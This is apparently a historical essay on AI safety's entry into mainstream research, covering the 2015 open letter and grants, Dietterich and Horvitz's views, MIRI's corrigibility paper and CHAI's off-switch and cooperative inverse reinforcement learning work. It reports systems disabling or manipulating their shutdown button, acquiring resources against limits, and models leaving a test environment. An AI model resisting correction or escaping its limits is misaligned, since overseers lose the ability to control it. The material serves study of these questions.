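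*AI Magazine* published the letter and the paper in its Winter 2015 issue, nearly a year after the conference. Work from MIRI and FHI, which had mostly circulated outside the field's main venues, was thus cited in the magazine of AAAI, the main learned society in AI. The editor printed the letter under "Letters to the Editor", so its publication did not amount to a position by AAAI.

### The newspapers' version

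Journalists reported the letter before most researchers could have read it. CNET and BBC News presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in AI research, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Neither quoted the people who drafted it, and both included earlier warnings from Musk and Hawking.

Participants objected to the press coverage. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial systems. Selman told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm the public. He thought runaway AI was a question for "a few people" to define, and "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that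 pursue a broad goal in unexpected ways, such as mortgage software that violates an applicant's privacy.

Selman also thought that people who had worked in AI for twenty or thirty years understood the problem of scaling better than newcomers. Many problems in computer science grow exponentially harder as the number of variables increases, so extra computing power helps much less than an outsider might expect, which is a substantive objection to a fast intelligence explosion. Selman helped to organise the conference and signed the letter, but still considered the most famous danger remote.

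*Popular Science* was right that the letter contained no warning of doom. But on the day Musk announced his gift, the magazine added a correction admitting it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. Musk had said in a video that human civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. The newspapers misreported what the signatories had agreed to, but they were partly right about what worried some of the organisers and their main donor.

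### Musk's gift and the grants

Musk announced the gift on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). It was almost certainly not his only reason, since he had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and spoken in San Juan. But the letter let him present the money as support for the judgement of experts. Headlines instead presented it as a defence against robots, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015).

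FLI asked for short proposals by 1 March. It excluded work aimed at making AI more capable, and favoured research that would remain useful if AI became far more capable. Applicants could still work on a present-day problem if the solution might be a first step towards solving a long-term one, so researchers could apply without claiming to know anything about superintelligence.

Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting about $105 million in total. Musk had limited this first round to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, found more good proposals than $6 million would cover and added $1,186,000 (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). It considered the competition the first to explicitly seek to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Less than a year and a half earlier, Russell had told GiveWell that government money was unlikely until researchers had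 a technical framework, but private donors funded the work before there was one.

On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards. It put the total at about $7 million, although the amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. The 32 research projects received between $20,000 and $342,727 each, averaging about $149,000. The other five awards went to a new centre, conferences and education.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
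|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral reasoning | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety constraints in collective decisions | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting failures in AI systems | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
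| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting and explaining anomalies | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Explanations for complex AI systems | $200,000 |
| Daniel Weld, Washington | Ethics for planning programs | $200,000 |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Bart Selman, Cornell | Computational limits on scaling up AI | $24,950 |

Russell received the largest research project grant, but the largest award overall, more than a fifth of the money, went to Bostrom, a philosopher. Only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence", and no well-known AI professor led either of those projects. Most of the established researchers proposed work that clearly extended their existing research. Selman's small project concerned the computational limits he had described to *Popular Science*, so FLI was also paying for research that might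 weaken the case for alarm.

Dietterich's project shows how near-term work could serve both purposes. Early AI programs worked on problems such as chess, where everything about the world was known, and later ones used probabilities to represent uncertainty about possibilities their designers had listed. Dietterich wanted to study what he called "unknown unknowns", situations the designers had not anticipated. He explained in the announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), that a system can act cautiously if it notices it is in such a situation. This would help a self-driving car in unfamiliar weather and might also help with much more capable systems.

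The group behind the programme was small. Russell, Rossi and Selman had served on the conference committee. Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute and had written the research agenda with Russell, helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy disclosed friendships between its staff and several applicants, but judged that the review panel had chosen proposals for their quality and had not unduly favoured either academics or existing AI safety groups.

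Open Philanthropy was also pleased with the breadth of the projects, but more critical of the compressed schedule and of FLI's communication with applicants. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small for the work involved. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, even though Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had signed the open letter and the field's rapid progress was a main reason for the change of mood that Selman had described.

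The announcement came out the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, and Tegmark criticized the Terminator scenario for distracting people from the real issues. Dietterich welcomed the grants as president of AAAI, noting that many of the recipients were members. He then complained to Etopia News (2015) that CNET's report on the grants was misleading. In March, he had said in Stauth (2015), *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work".

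## Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz: support for research, doubt about catastrophe

Dietterich had advised GiveWell on how a foundation could support AI safety research eleven months before he said the biggest risk was algorithms that "may not always work," a remark that can sound like a dismissal of the whole subject. He and Horvitz accepted that people might give a powerful system the wrong instructions but, unlike Russell, they expected people to be able to correct the mistake.

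Dietterich had held many leadership positions in the field by then. AIhub's *AI profiles an interview with Thomas Dietterich* (2019) lists him as founding president of the International Machine Learning Society and executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, in addition to president of AAAI from 2014 to 2016.

### Dietterich's advice to GiveWell

GiveWell spoke to Dietterich two months after it spoke to Russell, and again published notes instead of a transcript. According to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of machines improving machines, but saw no evidence that it was likely. He said that many writings on AI simply assumed it.

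Dietterich's most specific reason for doubt was that most intelligent systems could not run indefinitely, because they filled their memory with what they had learned. He had worked on CALO, a learning assistant that DARPA funded in the 2000s, which ran for about a week before its disks were full. Hardly anyone was studying how a machine should forget. Some of CALO's researchers went on to develop Apple's Siri, which he thought clearly posed no danger of runaway improvement.

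This describes the programs of 2014 well enough, but it is a weak argument against Good. Good's machine designs a successor, which can have a larger memory, so it does not need to run and learn forever. Dietterich also saw little economic incentive to build a machine with general human abilities, because he thought the value lay in tasks that machines do better than people. But a machine that does a job only as well as a person may still be worth a great deal if it costs less.

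He was more worried about crime. Malware that changes over time and bots that spread false information to move share prices were both feasible, yet no group within AI worked on law enforcement. He expected autonomous weapons to be feasible too, but thought violations of a ban would be hard to detect.

Dietterich told GiveWell that funding agencies cared less about safety than about making AI systems more capable. He thought grants would probably attract academics to safety questions, although the proposals might be difficult to judge. He wanted a foundation to pay for AAAI to organise meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and hoped to interest the National Science Foundation eventually. He had found the 2009 panel interesting but thought it had produced few concrete results.

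He also doubted that AI researchers alone were the right people to judge AI's safety. He said the developers of jet propulsion may not have been well placed to foresee whether people would use it to break the land speed record or to build bombers.

### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Dietterich (2015) made a much better argument in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, his answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. He made fun of the idea that researchers are piling up a kind of "Smartonium" that will explode once there is enough of it in one place. He argued that an explosion would not happen by accident and that someone would have to build a system that repeatedly carries out four steps.

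| Step | What the system must do | Feasible in 2015? | Can people stop the process here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run experiments on the world | Yes, a few automated scientists existed | He did not suggest it |
| 2 | Keep finding structure that makes hard problems easier | Uncertain | Only if no important shortcuts remain |
| 3 | Design and build new computing devices and algorithms | Yes | Perhaps by regulation, which would be hard to enforce |
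| 4 | Give the new devices autonomy and resources to do the same | He knew of no system that had done it | Yes, by limiting their resources |

The first step is needed because pure reasoning rarely extends knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider because they could not work out the answers by reasoning alone, and a superintelligence would face the same difficulty.

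The main technical doubt, which Selman had also raised in *Popular Science*, is about the second step. Most interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, which means that, as far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a program has to find the best combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions by trying them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a trillion for 40 decisions. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An intelligence explosion would therefore need a continuing supply of patterns that let programs skip most of the combinations.

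Dietterich did not rely on the supply running out, because few computer scientists would say their research had reached its limits. He gave an example in his later presidential address to AAAI. Between 1998 and 2010, the size of the satisfiability problems that programs could solve in a fixed time grew a thousandfold, mostly through better algorithms. Solving a satisfiability problem means finding a set of yes-or-no values that meets every constraint. Satisfiability is the classic example of a problem that is exponentially hard in the worst case, but worst-case difficulty is evidently a poor guide to how far clever methods can get on practical problems.

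Dietterich thought the danger lay in the fourth step, which he called "reproduction with autonomy". He expected nearly all of a system's offspring to fail, just as new software fails the first time, but he could not rule out an explosion if there were enough attempts. His remedy was to limit the system's resources. Some people feared that a devious system would persuade its keepers to give it more. He replied that such stories made great science fiction but that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources", as engineers did every day when they tested new devices.

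But an ordinary device does not try to get more resources while it is being tested, so everyday testing is poor evidence about a system that does. Dietterich treated autonomy and resources as things people grant to a system. Omohundro had argued that a capable system would try to acquire resources whatever its goal, and the essay contains no answer to this argument beyond the remark about fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment, which showed that limits on autonomy and resources can fail without anyone meaning to lift them, although those models were not designing successors.

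### From January to October 2015

Dietterich and Horvitz published the first version of their joint article on 26 January 2015, while AAAI was meeting in Austin, Texas. Dietterich was then president of AAAI, and Horvitz was a former president. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, posted the opening on its blog as Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They began with route planning, speech recognition and medicine, then mentioned "dystopian futures" in which superintelligent systems threaten humanity. They wrote that it was natural for new technologies to "generate new anxieties".

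Their verdict on those futures drew most of the attention. A post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, quotes their statement that doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They also called for more research on software errors, cyberattacks and badly given instructions, and wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for it. They wrote that nobody should put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely.

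In October, Dietterich and Horvitz published the revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading journal for computing professionals. They replaced the sentence about science fiction with a statement that computer scientists must keep investigating the possible loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the study found a significant risk, they wrote, the field would have to develop safety practices to reduce it.

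Dietterich and Horvitz remained doubtful. They argued that progress toward general intelligence had been surprisingly small, and that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. This repeated the second step of Dietterich's earlier argument. But complexity theory does not put those limits anywhere near human intelligence, and people also manage with approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that no one had formally explored the possibility of an explosion, and that systems redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps in competence.

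They also described a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. An autonomous system with access to weapons, large parts of the financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This argument made the concern easier for a sceptical colleague to accept, and it was the best reason in the article for studying loss of control early.

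It is hard to tell how much the two men changed their minds between January and October. In a March press release from Oregon State University, Dietterich still described machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people as more science fiction than scientific fact. In a video accompanying the October article, he told Communications of the ACM that there was no reason to expect a threshold beyond which machine intelligence would take off. Their request for research had become much broader, but their estimate of the risk had probably changed less. They never gave a number for "very small", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion, and a sensible research budget would be very different in those two cases.

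Microsoft nonetheless featured the new sentence prominently. In *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, written for Microsoft Research, Linn quoted the line about loss of control near the top, before the nearer-term risks. Linn also counted public fear of AI as a risk in itself.

### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

Most of the October article is about five nearer-term risks. The first is programming errors, which are harder to rule out when a system has learned its behaviour from data. The second is cyberattack, including attacks that alter the training data or the preferences a system works from. The third, which Dietterich and Horvitz called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, is that a system will follow an instruction literally instead of doing what the person intended. The fourth comes from shared autonomy, when control passes quickly between a person and a machine, as in airline accidents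 where pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. The fifth is the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth, which they wanted economists and political scientists to help address.

In the old tale, an apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In the article, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. If the car is designed only to minimize travel time, it might drive at 125 miles an hour (the figure in January had been 300). The passenger took it for granted that the car should not kill anyone and did not include that in the instruction.

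Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences were variations on this theme, and that it was "not a new problem". They saw Bostrom's paperclip factory as a badly instructed machine like the car, only more powerful. This agrees with the first of Russell's two premises, that the objective may not match what people value. They also treated the philosopher's thought experiment as a kind of design fault that engineers already know how to discuss.

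Their remedy was also close to Russell's. A system should work out what people intend instead of obeying them literally, and should judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable. It must know when to stop and "ask for directions", and it must "always be open for feedback". They suggested a second process that monitors whether the system behaves as its designer intended and intervenes if it doesn't.

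They left out Russell's second premise, that a sufficiently capable system has reason to protect itself from interference. A self-driving car trying to arrive quickly might treat a passenger's request to slow down as an obstacle. If it does, all the other safety features on the list depend on its openness to feedback. The references include Good and Bostrom but not Omohundro or Russell, who had made this part of the argument most clearly for computer scientists.

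### The workshop in Austin

On 25 January, the day before the first version of the article appeared, AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics at the same Austin meeting. Toby Walsh edited the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2015). A participant's account, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015), describes an attempt to bring together people who study how society should use AI and people who try to make machines behave ethically.

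The programme was an unusual mixture. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, followed the older tradition of machine ethics and proposed deriving ethical principles for machines from particular cases. Two other papers were much closer to the concerns of MIRI and FHI. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examined how a machine acquires its values, and Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, examined agents that corrupt the source of their own rewards.

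MIRI's contribution, "Corrigibility", dealt directly with openness to correction by analysing a system with a shutdown button. MIRI announced the paper's acceptance by the workshop in *New paper* (2014). In an invented example of the difficulty, a system assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being shut down, and expects people to press the button with probability one half. Its expected utility is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables it, so it disables the button.

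The designer might raise the utility of being shut down to 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 15 on average and certain shutdown is worth 20, so the system presses the button itself or frightens someone into pressing it. If both utilities are exactly 10, the system is indifferent between the two outcomes, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into the new subsystems it creates. According to MIRI, none of the proposals examined in the paper met every requirement, and this simple version of the problem remained "wide-open".

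A day later, Dietterich and Horvitz listed openness to feedback among the requirements for an AI system. The result does not apply to every machine, since few programs in 2015 maximised utility over so wide a range of actions. But nobody knew how to meet the requirement for the systems that worried Russell, and the evidence for this was in the proceedings of Dietterich's own society.

### Known and unknown unknowns

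Dietterich set out his research programme in his presidential address at the AAAI 2016 conference in Phoenix, published in *AI Magazine* as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). He began with applications that can kill people or do great financial damage: self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, the power grid and autonomous weapons. He argued that AI was not yet robust enough for any of them. He had become firmer about weapons since 2014, when he had dwelt on the difficulty of policing a ban, and now thought a treaty would be safer.

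Known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model covers, such as whether a patient has a disease on the system's list. A new disease would be an unknown unknown, the kind of uncertainty Dietterich was studying with his FLI grant. Designers cannot avoid unknown unknowns, because nobody can list every consequence of an action or every condition for starting a car, such as having no potato in the exhaust pipe. A complete model would also be undesirable, because a learned model's error rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the amount of training data. A model ten times as complex needs roughly ten times the data to do as well.

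| Sort of ignorance | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Robust optimisation | Plans against an imagined opponent who may spoil the estimates within a fixed budget |
| Known unknowns | Regularisation | Penalises complex models, which tend to memorise their training data |
| Known unknowns | Risk-sensitive objectives | Improves the worst outcomes instead of the average |
| Known unknowns | Robust inference | Looks for conclusions that survive errors in the probabilities |
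| Unknown unknowns | Detecting model failures | Notices inputs unlike those the system learned from |
| Unknown unknowns | Causal models | Relies on causes, which carry over to new situations better than correlations |
| Unknown unknowns | Portfolios | Uses several methods, so that one may work where another fails |
| Unknown unknowns | Expanding the model | Gives the system more knowledge of the world |

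The first four share the idea of an imagined opponent. Suppose a lorry can carry 1,050 kilograms, and each crate is labelled 100 kilograms but may be up to 50 kilograms heavier. A planner who trusts the labels loads ten crates, while one who fears that every crate is overweight loads seven. If the opponent can add only 150 kilograms in total, the safe number is nine. By varying that limit, the planner can see how much cargo must be left behind for each increase in safety.

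Risk-sensitive objectives work in a similar way. Dietterich gave the example of a conservation plan that does well on average but in which the species dies out a quarter of the time. A planner can instead maximise the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. In his illustration, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up some of the best results. He cited a proof that such a plan is also the best against an opponent who can distort the model's probabilities up to a fixed limit, so caution protects against some errors in the model as well as bad luck.

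Results for the unknown unknowns were much less encouraging. His group had trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories, and it put everything into one of them, including leaves and twigs. When the researchers let it reject objects if its confidence was low, it rejected 20 per cent of the insects that belonged to its categories and accepted 20 per cent of the objects that did not. A separate detector for unusual inputs did better in a test with letters of the alphabet, but when it missed fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar letters, it wrongly flagged half the familiar ones.

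Portfolios did better. One program that chose among several solvers for satisfiability problems solved 92 per cent of a test set within the time limit, against 80 per cent for the best single solver. However, a program can check whether it has solved such a problem, an advantage that most learning systems lack.

Dietterich also criticised optimisation itself, in terms similar to Russell's. He argued that it assumes the objective is correct, and that the best solution often lies at the edge of what is possible, where the model is most likely to be wrong. He compared it unfavourably with evolution, which maintains diverse populations and spare copies of genes and so produces organisms that survive surprises.

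In the address, Dietterich listed misspecified goals among five things a system must withstand, and called them a particularly serious form of human error. He repeated the example of the car and the airport. He then set aside misspecified goals, operator errors and cyberattacks to concentrate on faulty and incomplete models. He explained that even if researchers dealt with all the other problems, the unknown unknowns would remain. He acknowledged support from FLI's grant programme, so Musk's money had helped to pay for an agenda that did not include superintelligence.

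### The charge of avoiding the hard problem

The LessWrong post accused Dietterich and Horvitz in early 2015 of avoiding this. Its writer argued mainly that self-monitoring was no solution yet, because AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had lost track of a situation, and that the two men had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem. The writer suspected that they did not really believe superintelligence was possible and that they imagined an endless series of slightly better Siris.

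Dietterich's results with insects and letters support the point about self-monitoring. The suspicion about both men's beliefs looks wrong. Dietterich had told GiveWell that most AI researchers thought human-like general intelligence was possible, and he had declined to rule out an intelligence explosion. Horvitz expected machines to reach human-level consciousness, according to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. Both doubted instead that people would lose control of AI.

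Several readers defended the article. One, with the username jsteinhardt, was presumably the Jacob Steinhardt who had joined GiveWell's conversation with Russell. He complained that the post had cut off a paragraph in the middle and misrepresented two people whose views he knew. The writer added the missing text and withdrew the title. Another commenter pointed out that both men had signed FLI's open letter, and that one phrase in their article, probably the one about being always open for feedback, restated the problem that Nate Soares had presented at the Austin workshop with Dietterich in the audience. The commenter thought it more effective "to treat AI safety issues as mainstream than fringe".

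That reply is somewhat persuasive. Russell had said in February 2014 that the subject's reputation kept young scientists away from it. By the end of 2015, the president of AAAI and a former president had used a journal read throughout computer science to call for the study of superintelligence, and AAAI had published work by MIRI in its workshop proceedings, so a student could cite either publication to a doubtful supervisor.

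But the work they made respectable mostly resembled existing research, such as verification, anomaly detection and the handover of control between driver and car. Progress on these would help with many dangers, and perhaps with very capable systems too, but it would not solve the problem of building a machine that has no reason to resist correction. The criticism is still valid on that problem, since Dietterich set it aside in Phoenix and assumed in the Edge essay that engineers could easily stay in control.

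### Horvitz in public, 2015–2017

Horvitz's best-known statement came from a video he made after AAAI awarded him its Feigenbaum Prize in January 2015. Asked about losing control of certain kinds of intelligence, he said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Newspapers contrasted this with Hawking's warning from the month before, as in The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*. HuffPost's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* drew a sharper contrast with Bill Gates, the founder of Horvitz's own company, who was worried.

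The reports made the remark sound more complacent than it was. Horvitz added that people would be "very proactive", so his confidence rested partly on the precautions he expected them to take. Only months earlier, he had proposed a century of studies whose topics included loss of control. A forecast like this is hard to use as an argument against funding precautions, because it partly depends on people taking them.

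In 2016 Horvitz helped to found the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups to discuss AI and recommend good practice. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) writes that scientists from industry, universities and non-profit research centres founded it, and that he was the founding chair. It was meant to support the responsible development of AI in general. Russell had complained to GiveWell that no single organisation issued guidance to the field. The partnership's membership answered that complaint, although it can only make recommendations. Horvitz credits it with significant contributions, but as its first chair he is not a neutral source.

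On 30 November 2016 Horvitz testified on AI before a US Senate subcommittee. By July 2017 he was treating superintelligence as a subject on which informed people disagreed. He wanted them to work through their differences in conversation, and he wanted experts in software verification, security and failsafe design to help spell out how things might go wrong. Most of the concerns he listed then were nearer-term, including biased classifiers, surveillance, manipulation and job losses.

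### The letters of 2023 and afterwards

Three public statements in 2023 gave AI researchers a chance to take sides. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on 22 March for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* names Bengio, Russell and Selman in a sample of its most prominent signatories, but the sample doesn't show whether Dietterich or Horvitz signed.

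Dietterich and Horvitz did both sign a letter from current and past leaders of AAAI. The signatories hoped that others would join them in harnessing AI "for the betterment of all humanity", and noted that ethics has a place in the society's conferences. Selman signed both this letter and FLI's call for a pause, so signing this one did not imply opposition to a pause.

The shortest of the three was a single sentence, released on 30 May, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the most prominence to Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does not establish whether Dietterich or Horvitz signed, and the AAAI letter alone is too general to show how either now rated the danger of extinction.

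Dietterich kept working on robustness. In an undated talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he looked for lessons in air traffic control and nuclear power, where teams seldom make fatal mistakes. His definition of robustness now included staying safe despite errors in how the problem was formulated, such as the badly chosen objective he had put aside in Phoenix. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) reported to IJCAI on what researchers had learned since his address. Anomaly detection was still prominent, and he added the detection of near misses.

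Horvitz tested an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022, while the model was still confidential, and obtained permission to show it to experts in other disciplines. He later published their essays. In June 2024 he said he was excited by the science but "cautious and concerned" about how people might use it. The risks he listed included damage to information and the media, biosecurity, unfairness, and failures of safety and reliability, but not superintelligence. He also wrote that much of how these models work in detail "remains a mystery". Dietterich had said in 2015 that people must not grant autonomy to systems they do not understand.

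## The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016

In his Phoenix address in 2016, Dietterich set aside the problem of a machine with the wrong objective. Later that year Russell opened a research centre to work on it. Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell wanted AI systems to stay under human control even if they became more capable than people. He said this would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions", according to TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016). CHAI's researchers soon published proofs, but these were about games between one person and one robot, which were far simpler than the systems Russell had in mind.

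### The grant and the reasons for it

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. He had committed most of this or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

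Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year.

Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were at Berkeley, as was Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist. Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. Selman had publicly played down the risk of runaway AI in 2015, so collaborators evidently did not have to share Russell's estimate of the danger.

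Open Philanthropy funded the centre mainly to help establish AI safety as an academic field. It expected that curious researchers would find it much easier to learn about the subject, discuss it and perhaps make a career of it, and that those already working on it would have more time to do so. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It had the impression, from its own unfinished study of how new fields develop, that successful philanthropists very often funded academic centres.

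Russell himself was another reason for the funding. The funder thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. It knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, so the plan probably depended heavily on him.

Open Philanthropy published a forecast giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. It published no list of reservations, and because the forecast combined both conditions, it doesn't show which one Open Philanthropy doubted more. Open Philanthropy also knew of nobody else likely to give a substantial sum soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for between $7 million and $10 million over ten years, but competition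 was intense and the decision was months away, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for it. Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, which may have discouraged blunter criticism.

### Learning an objective from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each outcome, and the program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function. Suppose a commuter regularly rides a half-empty train that takes 30 minutes instead of a crowded one that takes 20. A program might infer that a seat is worth more than ten minutes to her. But she might dislike noise, or have a friend on the slower train. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the program needs further assumptions or observations to choose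 among them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explained why inverse reinforcement learning alone would not achieve value alignment. A robot should not adopt the wishes it observes as its own, but giving it the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward would easily prevent that.

The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if the robot were not there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches a watching robot very little. The assumption rules out what a good teacher would do, such as explaining the steps, showing the robot where the spare coffee is and letting it try, even if the first cups were bad.

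### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell and his colleagues therefore described value alignment as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The table lists the elements of the game and what each one is in their example about making office supplies.

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
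| States | The situations the world can be in | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
| Actions | What each player can do | The person makes 2 items; the robot makes 50 of each kind or 90 of one |
| Transitions | How likely each next state is after the players act | The stock grows by the number of items made |
| Reward function | What both players earn, given a number θ that only the person knows | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
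| Starting distribution | What both players know about the initial state and θ | Every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | Later rewards count in full here |

The person goes first while the robot watches, then the robot works alone. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values staples slightly more than paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. An expert who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects expert behaviour infers that she values both equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

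By the same calculation, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so the two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, making two paperclips and making one of each are equal when θ is 51/92, or about 0.55. Between those values, the person does better by demonstrating one of each, even though that isn't her own best action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert.

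Their other main result is that this game is easier to solve than the general problem of finding the best joint plan for two players with private information, which takes time that grows doubly exponentially. Because the person's only private information is θ, the researchers could turn the search for the best pair of strategies into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. With 1,000 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, that decision-maker has 10,000 hidden states to consider. The robot also doesn't need the history of the game, only its current belief about θ.

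They then tested instructive demonstrations on a simulated robot that moved around a grid. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from these demonstrations than from expert ones, by every measure. But the "person" giving the demonstrations was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, objects that people may find it easier to do a task well than to work out which demonstration would teach a robot best.

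Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their solution assumes someone can program both players to follow a coordinated plan, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. This made larger problems solvable, and in these the simulated person still taught the robot, which interpreted the person's actions as teaching. According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave, researchers later renamed these models assistance games because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory.

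### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to Omohundro's claim that a machine with a goal has reason to avoid being switched off. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much a person would value the result. It can act immediately without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

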